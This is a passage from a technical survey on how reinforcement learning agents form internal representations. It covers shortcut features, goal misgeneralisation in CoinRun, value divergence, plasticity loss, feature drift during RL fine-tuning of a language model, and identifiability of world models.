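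The passive agent did better the more of the active agent's early layers it reused, training only the layers after them. When it trained only the final linear layer, it matched the active agent. This could mean that active learning produces a better encoder, or that an agent with fewer trainable weights can go wrong in fewer ways. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The finding did not hold in Pong, which the researchers attribute to the game having only three actions, most of which have no irreversible consequences. Other researchers had trained agents successfully on fixed data, but they used 200 million steps of varied experience, while the passive agent drew on only the latest million. Giving the passive agent a larger store of experience helped, but mostly delayed its decline. Even so, the experiment shows that training data alone cannot explain an agent's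 behaviour, since two agents with the same data and architecture disagreed about most states.

### Shortcuts in demonstrations

Behaviour also affects which features are useful for prediction. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy trained on this footage can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. It fails on the road because the light comes on only after the car has begun to brake. The light is a shortcut feature, and its correlation with braking was created by the driver's own actions. With the dashboard covered, the same method learns to brake for pedestrians.

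The researchers tested the idea in several tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the observation. In Pong, this action appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. Policies that received the number predicted the expert's actions on unseen demonstrations better than policies that did not, but earned less reward when they played.

History can do the same damage without any added number. The previous section explained why a state often has to include past observations. But past observations also reveal past actions, and a driver's action at one moment is usually the same as a moment before. de Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game, where one policy received the car's recent path and the other did not:

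| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with history predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse. In classification, lower error on unseen examples is the usual evidence that a model has learned the right thing. Here that measure favoured the wrong policy, because the unseen examples also came from the expert's driving, where the shortcut still worked.

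The proposed remedy was to train one network that could act on any subset of the factors in its learned state, then let it play with different subsets and keep the one that earned the most reward. For Pong, the encoder produced 30 numbers, which gives about a billion subsets, so the method estimated how much each number contributed instead of trying every combination. It kept the numbers that encoded the ball and paddles, discarded those that encoded the added digit, and recovered the performance lost when the digit was added. The method works best when each number tracks a single factor. In a simpler task, where a car has to climb a hill, mixing the factors together lowered the reward from −137 to −145, or from −140 to −165 when the method queried an expert instead.

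Later work has found the same problem in many forms. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with policies that repeat their previous action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists others, including driving policies that learn from the speedometer that a stopped car stays stopped, and general-purpose robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Each case has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another. The general remedy is to query the expert during training, as DAgger does, but this is expensive. More demonstrations do not always help. In one design that the 2026 paper analyses, copying an input is the exact solution to the imitation problem, so no amount of data removes the shortcut.

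Some researchers attribute these failures to the compounding errors described above, in which the policy drifts into states that the demonstrations do not cover, rather than to causal confusion. Which account is right affects whether an explanation of the policy is true. If the policy brakes because of the light, "it braked for the pedestrian" is false even on familiar roads, but if the problem is drift into unfamiliar states, that explanation may be true on familiar roads and fail only elsewhere.

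### Shortcuts that earn reward

An agent that learns from its own rewards would soon stop relying on the brake light, because a car that brakes only when the light is already on never starts braking. Trial and error removes shortcuts that fail when the agent is in control, but not those that work throughout training.

The opponent's paddle in Pong is a shortcut of this kind, because it follows the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* recorded the heights of the paddle and the ball during 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 99.6%. The game's program produces this correlation, so nothing the agent does while practising against this opponent would break it. The paddle may even be the more reliable signal, because the ball flickers on the screen. The researchers noticed the problem in agents that choose actions by a readable decision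 tree over named features. In one such tree, the decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. Like the deep network in the first section, these agents failed when the opponent was invisible, and fell to the level of random play. Agents trained without any information about the opponent could play with the opponent visible or invisible, so the ball is enough to play well.

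Hiding the opponent also makes the screen look unfamiliar, which could harm even an agent that tracks the ball. A better test leaves the opponent visible but stops it from moving while the ball travels towards the agent. The game should be no harder, since the agent still has the same ball to return. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), a deep Q-network that had beaten the normal opponent by 19 points lost to this one by 15. PPO, the actor-critic algorithm from the previous section, went from winning by 18 points to losing by 15. Three other algorithms also went from winning to losing, so reliance on the opponent's paddle is common. It is not inevitable, since IMPALA, an actor-critic method with a different network, still won by 6 points, down from 9.

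The same work altered 17 Atari games, mostly to make them easier, and every type of agent did worse overall. About 130 people also played 15 of the games. Each person practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played one game and its altered version. People scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games.

Other failures may not have come from a shortcut. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. When the experimenters stopped all the cars, PPO's score fell from 31 to about 8, while IMPALA's rose from 33 to 35. PPO's behaviour depended on moving cars, but we can't tell from the result which feature it used, or whether the still cars just produced a learned state unlike any in training. In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo has to rescue her young, PPO fell from 13,525 points to 0 after the experimenters removed the monkeys and the coconuts they throw. Part of this loss was unavoidable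 because punching monkeys earns points, but a score of 0 means the agent typically failed to complete the rescue too. The Pong result is easier to interpret because the experimenters had a specific shortcut in mind and changed only that.

In some games the agent's own progress creates the shortcut. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) studied agents that played Sonic the Hedgehog and were rewarded according to how far right the character had moved. Heat maps of the trained agents highlighted the timer, the clouds and the background textures. The background scrolls backwards as the character runs forwards, so it indicates how far the agent has come. Because the background responds to the agent's actions, it is not strictly a distractor.

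An agent that received only the scoreboard and timer reached the same training reward, 5,000, as one that received the whole screen. Covering the scoreboard during training raised the average reward on 11 new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between training runs was 40, so the gains are probably real, but they are small compared with the drop from 5,000 in training to little more than 1,000 on new levels.

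Song and colleagues model such cases by splitting the observation into two parts:

observation = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

The function f produces features that have the same meaning in every level, such as the character and its enemies. The function g_θ produces features that depend on the level θ, such as the background, and h combines the two sets of features. Both f and g_θ depend on the true state s, so within one level a policy can use the features from either. In a simplified linear version of the problem, any weighted mixture of the two sets solves a single training level equally well, but only a policy that puts all its weight on the features from f works in every level.

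### The coin at the end of the level

A shortcut can also change the goal an agent appears to pursue. In the game CoinRun, the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on many levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one the reward was meant to teach.

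The reward was correct, but "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents learned to find coins anywhere if the training coins were spread over the last 20% of the level. But a little variety is not always enough. In a maze where a mouse had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region in the top right corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

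Success rates can hide this kind of failure because an agent that runs right will often bump into a coin on the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the end still collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small lead may come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Even saying that the agent wanted to reach the end of the level is too simple. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its value estimates were highest near the end, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the wall at the end passable. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall, so an actor following them should have stopped there or returned to it. Instead, the actor ran through the wall in all 114 cases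 where it got that far. It had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall rather than the coin.

In training, an observer would have seen only an agent running to a coin and collecting it. Until the experimenters changed the game, the observer could not have told from this behaviour whether the agent was heading for the coin, heading for the wall or always going right.

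### Counterfactuals without a dataset

Many explanations rely on changes of this sort. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different output. If a bank's model refuses a loan, for example, the applicant may learn that the model would have granted it if their income had been slightly higher. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes the usual method for classifiers, which is to search the training data for an example that is as similar as possible to the original but produces the desired output. This keeps the search realistic, because the training data describes real applicants.

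A reinforcement learning agent has no such dataset to start with. Researchers can make one by recording the agent as it acts, but the recordings cover only situations its policy leads to. Recordings of the CoinRun agent on its training levels, for example, contain no coin in the middle of a level. In AIhub's interview *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning* (2022), Gajcin adds that some useful counterfactuals change the agent's goal rather than its surroundings. If a self-driving car fails to slow down and crashes, the best explanation may be that it would have slowed down if it had put safety before speed. Recordings of the car acting on its actual priorities are unlikely to show it doing so.

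Similarity is also a poor measure of how easily an agent can get from one state to another. Gajcin gives the example of a chess player who asks in what position a certain move would have been best. A search based on similarity might return a board that differs by only a piece or two but that the player can't legally reach from the current position. In Pong, two states may differ only in whether the ball is moving left or right, but the ball has to travel to a paddle and bounce before the first state can lead to the second. Gajcin and Dusparic therefore argue that counterfactuals for agents need a new definition. In the interview, Gajcin proposes that it should include reachability, meaning how many actions it takes to get from the original state to the alternative, and how likely those actions are to succeed.

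This requirement is sensible if the explanation is meant to advise a person on what to do, but it can make it harder to find out why an agent acted. To tell whether a Pong agent follows the ball or the opponent's paddle, an experimenter needs a state in which the two are at different heights. The opponent's program keeps them close together, so such states are rare or absent in normal play, and the experimenters had to create them by altering the game's memory. A search limited to reachable states would mostly return examples in which the ball and the paddle had moved together, and these would fit both explanations. But the further a test state is from the training states, the more likely it is that a change in behaviour only reflects unfamiliarity. This may be what happened to PPO when the cars in Freeway stopped.

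## How training changes the representation over time

An agent that learns by bootstrapping uses its own estimates in its training targets, so the targets change during training, unlike a classifier's fixed labels. Targets and predictions depend on the same encoder, so a training step that changes the encoder changes both. This creates a second feedback loop, in addition to the one between the agent's behaviour and its data. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces runaway value estimates to the fact that bootstrapping methods typically do not minimise any fixed objective.

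### Two states and one weight

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the danger with a 1997 example that has two states and one weight, w. The encoder outputs 1 for the first state and 2 for the second, so the estimated values are w and 2w. The first state always leads to the second, which nearly always leads back to itself until the episode ends. Every reward is 0, so both true values are 0 and w = 0 is exactly right.

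Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the step size is 0.1 and the agent updates only the first state. Each update is then

w ← w + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 2w − w) = 1.08w

If w starts at 1, the target for the first state is 1.8, which is 0.8 above its estimated value. The update raises w to 1.08, but this also raises the target to 1.944, so the gap grows to 0.864. After 100 updates, w is about 2,200. With a fixed label of 0, each update would multiply w by 0.9, leaving it at about 0.00003 after 100 updates.

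The runaway growth requires three conditions. The states share a feature, so raising the first state's value also raises the second's. Bootstrapping then feeds the second value back into the target for the first. Finally, the data is unrepresentative because the agent never updates the second state. An update there would multiply w by 0.96, and w would shrink if the agent spent ten steps in the second state for each step in the first. The table shows how common remedies affect this example.

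| Remedy | Ingredient it removes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Store a separate value for each state | Shared features | The first value settles at 0.9 times the second |
| Train towards the observed return | Bootstrapping | w shrinks by 10% per update |
| Update states as often as the policy visits them | Unrepresentative data | w shrinks by 28% per pass, with ten steps in the second state |
| Add up ten rewards before using an estimate | Part of the bootstrapping | w shrinks by 3% per update |
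| Compute targets with a frozen copy of the network | None | w still grows, by up to 80% each time the agent refreshes the copy |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that any two of shared features, bootstrapping and learning from a different policy's data are safe together. TD-Gammon, an early program that learned backgammon by playing against itself, used the first two but learned from its current policy's games.

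Each full remedy has a drawback. An agent cannot store a separate value for every possible screen image, observed returns arrive only at the end of an episode, and training only on the current policy's data means throwing away old experience. Other remedies keep all three ingredients and change the update rule. The residual gradient method, from 1995, adjusts w to reduce the gap between the estimate and its target, taking into account that w affects both. In the example this shrinks w by 6.4% per update, but in general the method settles on different values from ordinary bootstrapping. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) describes two later methods, gradient and emphatic temporal-difference learning, as the most important solutions for estimating the values of a given policy. Van Hasselt and colleagues observed in 2018 that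 few people used such methods in practice and that most did not extend to neural networks.

They also tested how often deep networks run into the problem, using 336 variants of the deep Q-network on 57 Atari games. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, no true value can exceed 100. No estimate grew without limit, but with plain Q-learning the estimates passed 100 in 61% of runs, and many rose above a million before falling back. Adding up ten rewards before bootstrapping, instead of one, cut the share of such runs under plain Q-learning from 94% to 21%. Estimates passed 100 more often with larger networks (67% of runs) than with small ones (53%). The researchers had expected larger networks to be more stable, because they can keep the values of different states further apart.

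Most agents with impossible value estimates played badly. A few played reasonably well with estimates of around 1,000, presumably because the estimates still put the actions in roughly the right order. The expected return displayed for such an agent would be badly wrong even though its choices were sensible.

### Four kinds of deterioration

Values that stay finite can still damage the encoder. Researchers describe the damage with four terms that are easy to confuse.

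Loss of feature rank means that the components of the learned state increasingly duplicate one another. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure it by collecting the network's last-layer features for many states and actions in a matrix. The singular values of the matrix, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d, indicate how strongly the features vary along each independent direction. The effective rank is the smallest k for which

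(σ₁ + … + σ_k) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 0.99

Four features with singular values of 50, 49, 0.6 and 0.4, for example, have an effective rank of 2.

A dormant unit is a neuron whose output stays close to zero whatever the input. A layer can lose rank without any dormant units if the outputs of its units all rise and fall together.

Loss of plasticity is a decline in the network's ability to learn something new. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measure plasticity by giving the network a new task and a fixed number of training steps:

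plasticity = (error before − error after) / error before

A network that cuts its error from 0.5 to 0.1 scores 0.8. Measuring plasticity requires training the network further, whereas rank and dormancy can be measured without more training.

Primacy bias is an agent's tendency to overfit to the experience it collects first, when its policy is still poor. It is one possible reason that the network loses plasticity.

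Kumar and colleagues found that deep Q-networks trained on stored Atari games ended up with an effective rank of only 20 to 100, although they had 512 features. Performance generally fell along with the rank. The rank did not collapse when networks learned from observed returns, or when they learned the correct values directly in a small grid world, so the researchers attributed the collapse to bootstrapping. In their simplified model, each round of training reproduces strong patterns in its targets almost completely and weak patterns less well, and the next round's targets are computed from the result. Ignoring discounting and new rewards, a pattern reproduced at 99% each round keeps 82% of its strength after 20 rounds, while one reproduced at 90% keeps only 12%. In the grid world, the rank collapsed even when every round started with a fresh network, which suggests that the loss passes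 from round to round through the targets, not just the weights.

Lyle and colleagues (2022) linked moving targets to a loss of capacity, and Nikishin and colleagues (2022) described primacy bias and countered it by periodically resetting network weights. Sokar and colleagues (2023) identified dormant units in reinforcement learning and proposed recycling them during training. Moalla and colleagues (2024) connected collapsing representations with failures of PPO, which trains on fresh data. The cause of primacy bias is still disputed. Bordne and Biedenkapp cite a 2024 study that attributes it to values diverging early in training, when the agent has tried few actions, rather than to overfitting.

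### Why learning slows down

*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory with two mechanisms. Both start from the fact that an agent faces a slightly different learning problem in each round of training and begins each round with the weights that solved the previous problem.

The first mechanism concerns the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how a training step on one example changes the network's predictions for the others. If the matrix lacks full rank, small training steps cannot produce some combinations of changes in those predictions. The matrix has full rank with probability 1 if the network is large enough and its starting weights are random. This isn't guaranteed for weights left over from an earlier problem, which may be why resets and added noise help. The argument shows that the rank can fall, but it doesn't show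 that it has to.

The second mechanism is a weakening of the training signal. Suppose the agent stores every episode and samples from them equally. After k episodes, the newest makes up 1/k of the data. The old weights already minimise the error on the earlier data, so at the start of the next round

gradient = (1/k) × (gradient on the newest episode) + (effect of changed targets)

After 1,000 episodes, new experience contributes a thousandth as much to the gradient as it would on its own. The overall gradient shrinks at this rate only if the targets stay fixed, which the theory guarantees only for the last step of an episode, where the target includes no later value. At earlier steps, bootstrapping makes the targets change with later value estimates, which adds a second term to the gradient. The theorem doesn't determine how large this term is.

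Their remedy, Sample Weight Decay, samples recent experience more often. The weight of each stored step falls in a straight line with its age until it reaches a minimum:

weight = max(minimum, 1 − age/T)

The method improved average scores by 13.7% to 30.1% across three algorithms and several sets of tasks, mostly simulated robots. On a task where a humanoid robot must run, the gain was largest when the agent made five training updates per step of experience, the highest rate tested. As a check, the researchers reversed the weights to favour old experience, which shrank the gradients and worsened performance.

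These results fit the theory, but there is another possible explanation. Wu and colleagues also prove that how far an agent falls short of the best policy depends on its value errors in the states that its current policy and the best policy visit. Recent experience comes from policies similar to the current one, so sampling more of it should help even if the network's ability to learn stays the same. Reversing the weights does not separate the two explanations, because it also makes the data less relevant.

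Saheb Pasand, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations*, ask what shape the learned state should have if its targets are going to move. They analyse a value estimate that is a weighted sum of features, and let e be the difference between the current weights and the best weights at that moment. Its squared length changes at the rate

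−4 eᵀΣe − 2 eᵀΣ⁻¹ḃ

Here Σ measures how strongly the features vary, separately and together, and ḃ is the rate at which the average product of features and targets changes. The first term always reduces the error, while the second can increase it.

Suppose two unrelated features have a total variance of 2, and the drift is 1 for each. If both variances are 1, each weight eventually lags its best value by 0.5. If the variances are 1.9 and 0.1, the weight on the weak feature lags by 50, because learning corrects it slowly and the drift affects it more. The safest arrangement is therefore isotropic, meaning the features vary equally in every direction. The paper adds that the variation should follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which makes extreme values rare.

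To encourage this, the researchers added a training penalty that projects the learned states onto random directions and measures how far each projection is from a bell curve. They first tested it on an image classifier whose labels they reshuffled at intervals. Without the penalty, the network lost rank, gained dormant units and recovered poorly after each shuffle. The classifier chose no actions and did no bootstrapping, so changing targets alone can cause this damage. With the penalty, the network recovered faster and kept more of its rank.

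The penalty also improved a variant of Q-learning in 51 of 57 Atari games. The median gain in the area under the learning curve was 138% and the mean was 889%, so some games gained far more than most. Gains for PPO were smaller, and the researchers suggest this may be because PPO learns from fresher data. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the loss of plasticity in PPO also depends strongly on how much randomness the policy adds to its actions.

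The theorem assumes that the features' variances stay constant, but in practice the encoder keeps changing. A Gaussian state of this kind is also no easier to interpret, because an isotropic distribution is unchanged by rotation. The penalty therefore doesn't favour a state in which one component tracks the ball's height over one that spreads the height across all components.

Bordne and Biedenkapp tested whether noise worsens the loss of plasticity. They trained soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses stored experience, on three simulated robots, adding random noise to the observations or the actions. They compared the standard agent with versions that reset all their networks every 200,000 steps, used layer normalisation to keep activations in a stable range, or did both.

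Resets helped on the two harder tasks, and their average advantage across all three tasks grew with observation noise. Combining resets with normalisation did worse than resets alone at every noise level. On the four-legged running task, most agents that failed to beat random behaviour also had a severe loss of plasticity, and noise made this more common. On the easiest task, noisy observations left the agents with more plasticity, perhaps because the noise kept them from settling early on a simple behaviour.

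These are correlations, so reduced plasticity may have caused the failure to learn, or the failure may have reduced plasticity. The cause was clearer in the worst case. With heavy observation noise, the standard agent's values on the running task diverged and training did not recover, much as in the two-state example. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that for this algorithm, keeping values stable matters more than preventing overfitting to early data.

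### Feature names that go out of date

Training can change a network's learned state without changing its behaviour. If an encoder swaps two components and the next layer swaps its weights to match, the agent's actions stay the same. Suppose an analyst finds that component 37 of a Pong agent tracks the ball's height. After another million training steps, component 112 may track the ball while component 37 tracks the opponent's paddle. Because the ball and the paddle move almost together in ordinary play, component 37 would still seem to track the ball. Similarly, a probe trained on the earlier checkpoint to read the ball's height could return plausible values that now track the paddle.

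Some remedies for lost plasticity make labels for a network's internal features even less likely to stay accurate during training. A full reset replaces the network's weights with random ones, so there is no reason to expect earlier labels to apply afterwards, even if the agent soon plays as well as before. Recycling dormant units has the same effect on the units that are reset. An explanation that names internal features should therefore state which checkpoint it describes, and it needs retesting after further training.

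Analysing each checkpoint separately does not solve the problem, because the tools number features arbitrarily. Many researchers break a language model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If they train a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, feature 500 in the first does not correspond to feature 500 in the second.

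Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, followed a language model with 1.5 billion parameters through 600 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with 13 checkpoints including the starting model. They trained a single dictionary on activations from all the checkpoints together, so each feature number referred to the same direction in the activations throughout. The dictionary had 12,288 features, of which 32 were active at a time.

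About ten features accounted for most of the change, and the largest change in layer 27, close to the output, was more than four times the largest in layer 6. The overlap between the features active at the start and those active later, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either, fell smoothly from 1 to 0.716 by the end. If the starting and final sets were the same size, about one in six of the original features had dropped out.

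The features that grew stronger responded mainly to arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and the breaks between paragraphs or steps. Those that weakened responded to things like the objects and units in a problem. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

Training rewarded only correct answers inside a particular wrapper, and the share of responses with a valid wrapper rose from 9% to 53%. Accuracy under this rule rose from 5% to 17.5%, but accuracy regardless of format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Adding the strengthened directions to the original model's activations, without further training, gave accuracies of 19.2% and 33.3% respectively. These are slightly above the trained model's, although the confidence intervals overlap widely. So the measured drift caused at least part of the change in behaviour. The model had mostly learned to present answers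 it could already find, so the rewarded score alone would overstate how much it had improved at mathematics.

After another 2,000 training steps, accuracy regardless of format rose to 40.8%. The trained model also needed a particular group of features for arithmetic. Removing them cut its accuracy on school-level word problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a comparable group of formatting features barely changed it. But adding the arithmetic features to the original model recovered only a small part of the gain from training. These features stayed active while the trained model wrote its answer, whereas they faded in the original.

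Which features changed also depended on the training method. Across four reinforcement learning algorithms, the average rank correlation between the changes was 0.42. The weakened features were more consistent across algorithms than the strengthened ones, so labels from one training run may not reliably predict which features another run will strengthen.

This modest drift is weak evidence about agents that bootstrap. The main algorithm in the study, GRPO, scores complete answers and has no value function, so its targets do not contain the model's own value estimates. The model also started with a representation learned from earlier training on text, unlike an Atari agent that starts from random weights. Even for this model, the dictionary left 52% of the variation in the activations unexplained at the start and 54% at the end, and the method cannot detect drift in that part.

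## Why observations alone do not settle the representation

Two encoders can fit the same observations equally well and still learn different states. Suppose a camera films a robot's gripper, and each image depends on two factors: the gripper's height, z₁, and how wide it is open, z₂. The factors are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new quantities:

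u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

u and v each have a variance of (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Since they are jointly normal, they are independent standard normal variables, like height and opening. A program could draw every image from u and v by first converting them back to z₁ and z₂, and it would produce the same images with the same frequencies. So no collection of images, however large, can show which pair of numbers is the right description. People have words for height and opening but not for u, which mixes the two.

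A learned state is identifiable if the data and the assumptions together determine it, up to a stated ambiguity. In this example, any rotation of the state fits them equally well. Identifiability assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so when a state is not identifiable, neither more images nor a larger network can resolve the ambiguity. If an encoder gives height its own component, something other than the images must have favoured that result.

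### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem arises for any two or more independent factors that have a probability density. Infinitely many transformations leave the joint distribution of such factors unchanged but make every new component depend on every old one. Uniformly distributed factors are just as ambiguous as normal ones, because one can stretch each factor separately until it is normal, rotate the result and then undo the stretching.

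This means that no method using only separate observations can be guaranteed to find a disentangled state whenever the factors are independent. Suppose a method recovers z perfectly in one world. Another world, whose factors are a mixed version of z, produces the same observations, so the method wrongly returns z there too.

A method can still succeed in a particular world, but Locatello and colleagues conclude that it needs a prior that selects one solution and data whose structure makes that solution the right one. The theorem also concerns observations without order, actions or labels, whereas an agent knows what it did and what happened next.

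The same work trained more than 12,000 models on seven image collections, using six methods meant to produce disentangled states. The random starting weights and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method. It also found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels for the true factors.

### What prediction and actions add

Many recent world models, which predict the consequences of actions, use a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). These models train an encoder and a predictor together, so that the predictor can compute the next learned state from the current one without predicting pixels. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that a version of this training recovers a world's factors up to a rotation or reflection if those factors are normally distributed. Their proof uses pairs of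 related observations, such as successive video frames, but no actions.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, extended the result to an agent that acts. In their model, the state z and the action a determine the next state by

z′ = Az + Ba + noise

where A and B are fixed matrices. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- An unknown but invertible function g turns the state into the observation, so a single observation contains the whole state.
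- The state follows a standard normal distribution that stays the same over time, and the state and action are jointly normal.
- The noise is normal and independent of both the state and the action.
- The encoder's output h also follows a standard normal distribution and has as many components as the state.
- The predictor F is continuous and flexible enough to make the best possible prediction for any such encoder.

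Training minimises the average squared distance between h(g(z′)) and F(h(g(z)), a). Whether this recovers the state and the effects of actions depends on two quantities, which the paper calls margins.

The representation margin depends on R, the covariance matrix of the predictable part of the next state, Az + Ba. Each eigenvalue of R is the share of the variance in one direction that the agent could predict from the current state and action. The margin is

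λmin(R) − λmax(R)²

and it must be positive. With eigenvalues of 0.7 and 0.6, it is 0.6 − 0.49 = 0.11, so the condition holds. With 0.9 and 0.5, it is 0.5 − 0.81 = −0.31, so it fails.

The best prediction under squared error is an average, so training favours encoders whose next output is as predictable as possible. Any encoder can be written as a linear part plus curved parts, such as squares and products of the factors. At least a share λmin of the linear part is predictable in every direction, but at most a share λmax² of a curved part is, because squaring or multiplying factors compounds the uncertainty. If λmin is larger than λmax², any curvature makes the encoder's output less predictable, so the best encoder is linear. Since its output must also have variance 1 in every direction, it can only rotate or reflect the state. The proof doesn't apply with eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.5, because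 λmax² is then 0.81 and a curved function of the first factor might be more predictable than the second factor itself.

The transition margin measures how much the policy varies its action when the state stays the same. It is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of a given z, so it is zero if the state completely fixes the action in any direction. If both margins are positive, every perfectly trained model satisfies

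h(g(z)) = Qz

F(y, a) = QAQᵀy + QBa

for some rotation or reflection Q. The learned state is then a rotated copy of the true one, and the predictor gives the correct average outcome of every action, including actions that the policy rarely takes.

### When the policy hides the effect of its actions

Data collected under a single policy can fail to separate the effect of the state from the effect of the action. Suppose the true dynamics are z′ = 0.5z + 0.4a + noise, and the policy always chooses a = 0.5z. Substituting the policy gives z′ = 0.7z + noise, so any model in which the coefficient on z plus half the coefficient on a equals 0.7 fits the data equally well.

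| Model of the average outcome | Prediction at z = 1 for the usual action, 0.5 | Prediction at z = 1 for the action −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5z + 0.4a (true) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.7z (the action has no effect) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.9z − 0.4a (the effect is reversed) | 0.7 | 1.1 |

The representation margin is 0.49 − 0.49², or about 0.25, so training the encoder recovers z up to its sign. Even with z recovered, we cannot determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently until the policy takes different actions in the same state.

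In principle, a little variation in the actions settles which model is correct, but in practice it may not. Suppose the policy adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its action. The model in which actions have no effect is now wrong on the training data, but its squared error rises by only 0.4² × 0.1² = 0.0016, on top of an unavoidable error of about 0.51. If the actions varied around the usual one with a standard deviation of 1, its extra error would be 0.16, a hundred times as large. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which some predictor with extra error δ on the policy's own actions has an error of δ divided by the transition margin on more varied actions. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that a model correctly predicts the effects of other actions.

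They tested both conditions in simulations with two-dimensional states, using four different functions that distorted the state to produce observations. They ran each setting five times, with 100,000 steps of experience per run. In the first test, actions were random, the larger eigenvalue of R was 0.6 and the smaller one ranged from 0.1 to 0.6, so the representation margin ran from −0.26 to 0.24. Errors in the learned state and in the predictions both fell as the smaller eigenvalue rose. Neither error changed suddenly where the margin crossed zero, so a positive margin is sufficient for recovery but may not be necessary.

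The second test varied the standard deviation of the action's random part from 0 to 1 and kept the representation margin between 0.118 and 0.140. With no randomness, the model accurately predicted the outcomes of the policy's usual actions but made large errors for actions drawn from a wider range. Its estimates of A and B both improved as the randomness increased. The researchers then used each model to choose among 210 six-step plans for reaching 180 goals. Plans based on data with little variation often ended far from the goal, but the error almost disappeared once there was enough variation.

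### Skilled agents and narrow data

Real training data often resembles the difficult case, because a skilled policy tends to act the same way in the same situation. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes how a model trained on such data can ignore the action it receives and predict what usually happens under the policy. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *IADD-TR*, give the example of a self-driving car that accelerates strongly near the start of its route and brakes near the destination. Because braking occurs at positions further along the route, a model may learn that braking moves the car forward.

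*Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) reports the same failure in models that generate video. Models trained on successful demonstrations tend to show a plausible expert-like future whatever action the user commands. The paper proves that the training data limits how strongly a model's predictions can depend on the action, so a larger model alone cannot solve the problem. In simulated manipulation tasks, a model trained on 3,000 demonstrations plus 500 episodes chosen for their varied effects followed commands to move the robot's hand as well as one trained on 300,000 expert episodes.

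The most direct remedy is to try two different actions from the same state, which *Two Actions from One State* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does by restoring a simulator to a saved state. In the example above, the actions 0.5 and −0.5 lead to average outcomes that differ by 0.4 whatever the value of z, so the comparison isolates the effect of the action. On three visual control tasks, a model trained only on the policy's behaviour predicted the effects of actions no better than a constant guess. Adding paired outcomes raised planning success by up to 14%. In a task where the effect of an action differed between hidden zones, adding 1,024 pairs helped more than adding 1.2 million steps of ordinary behaviour.

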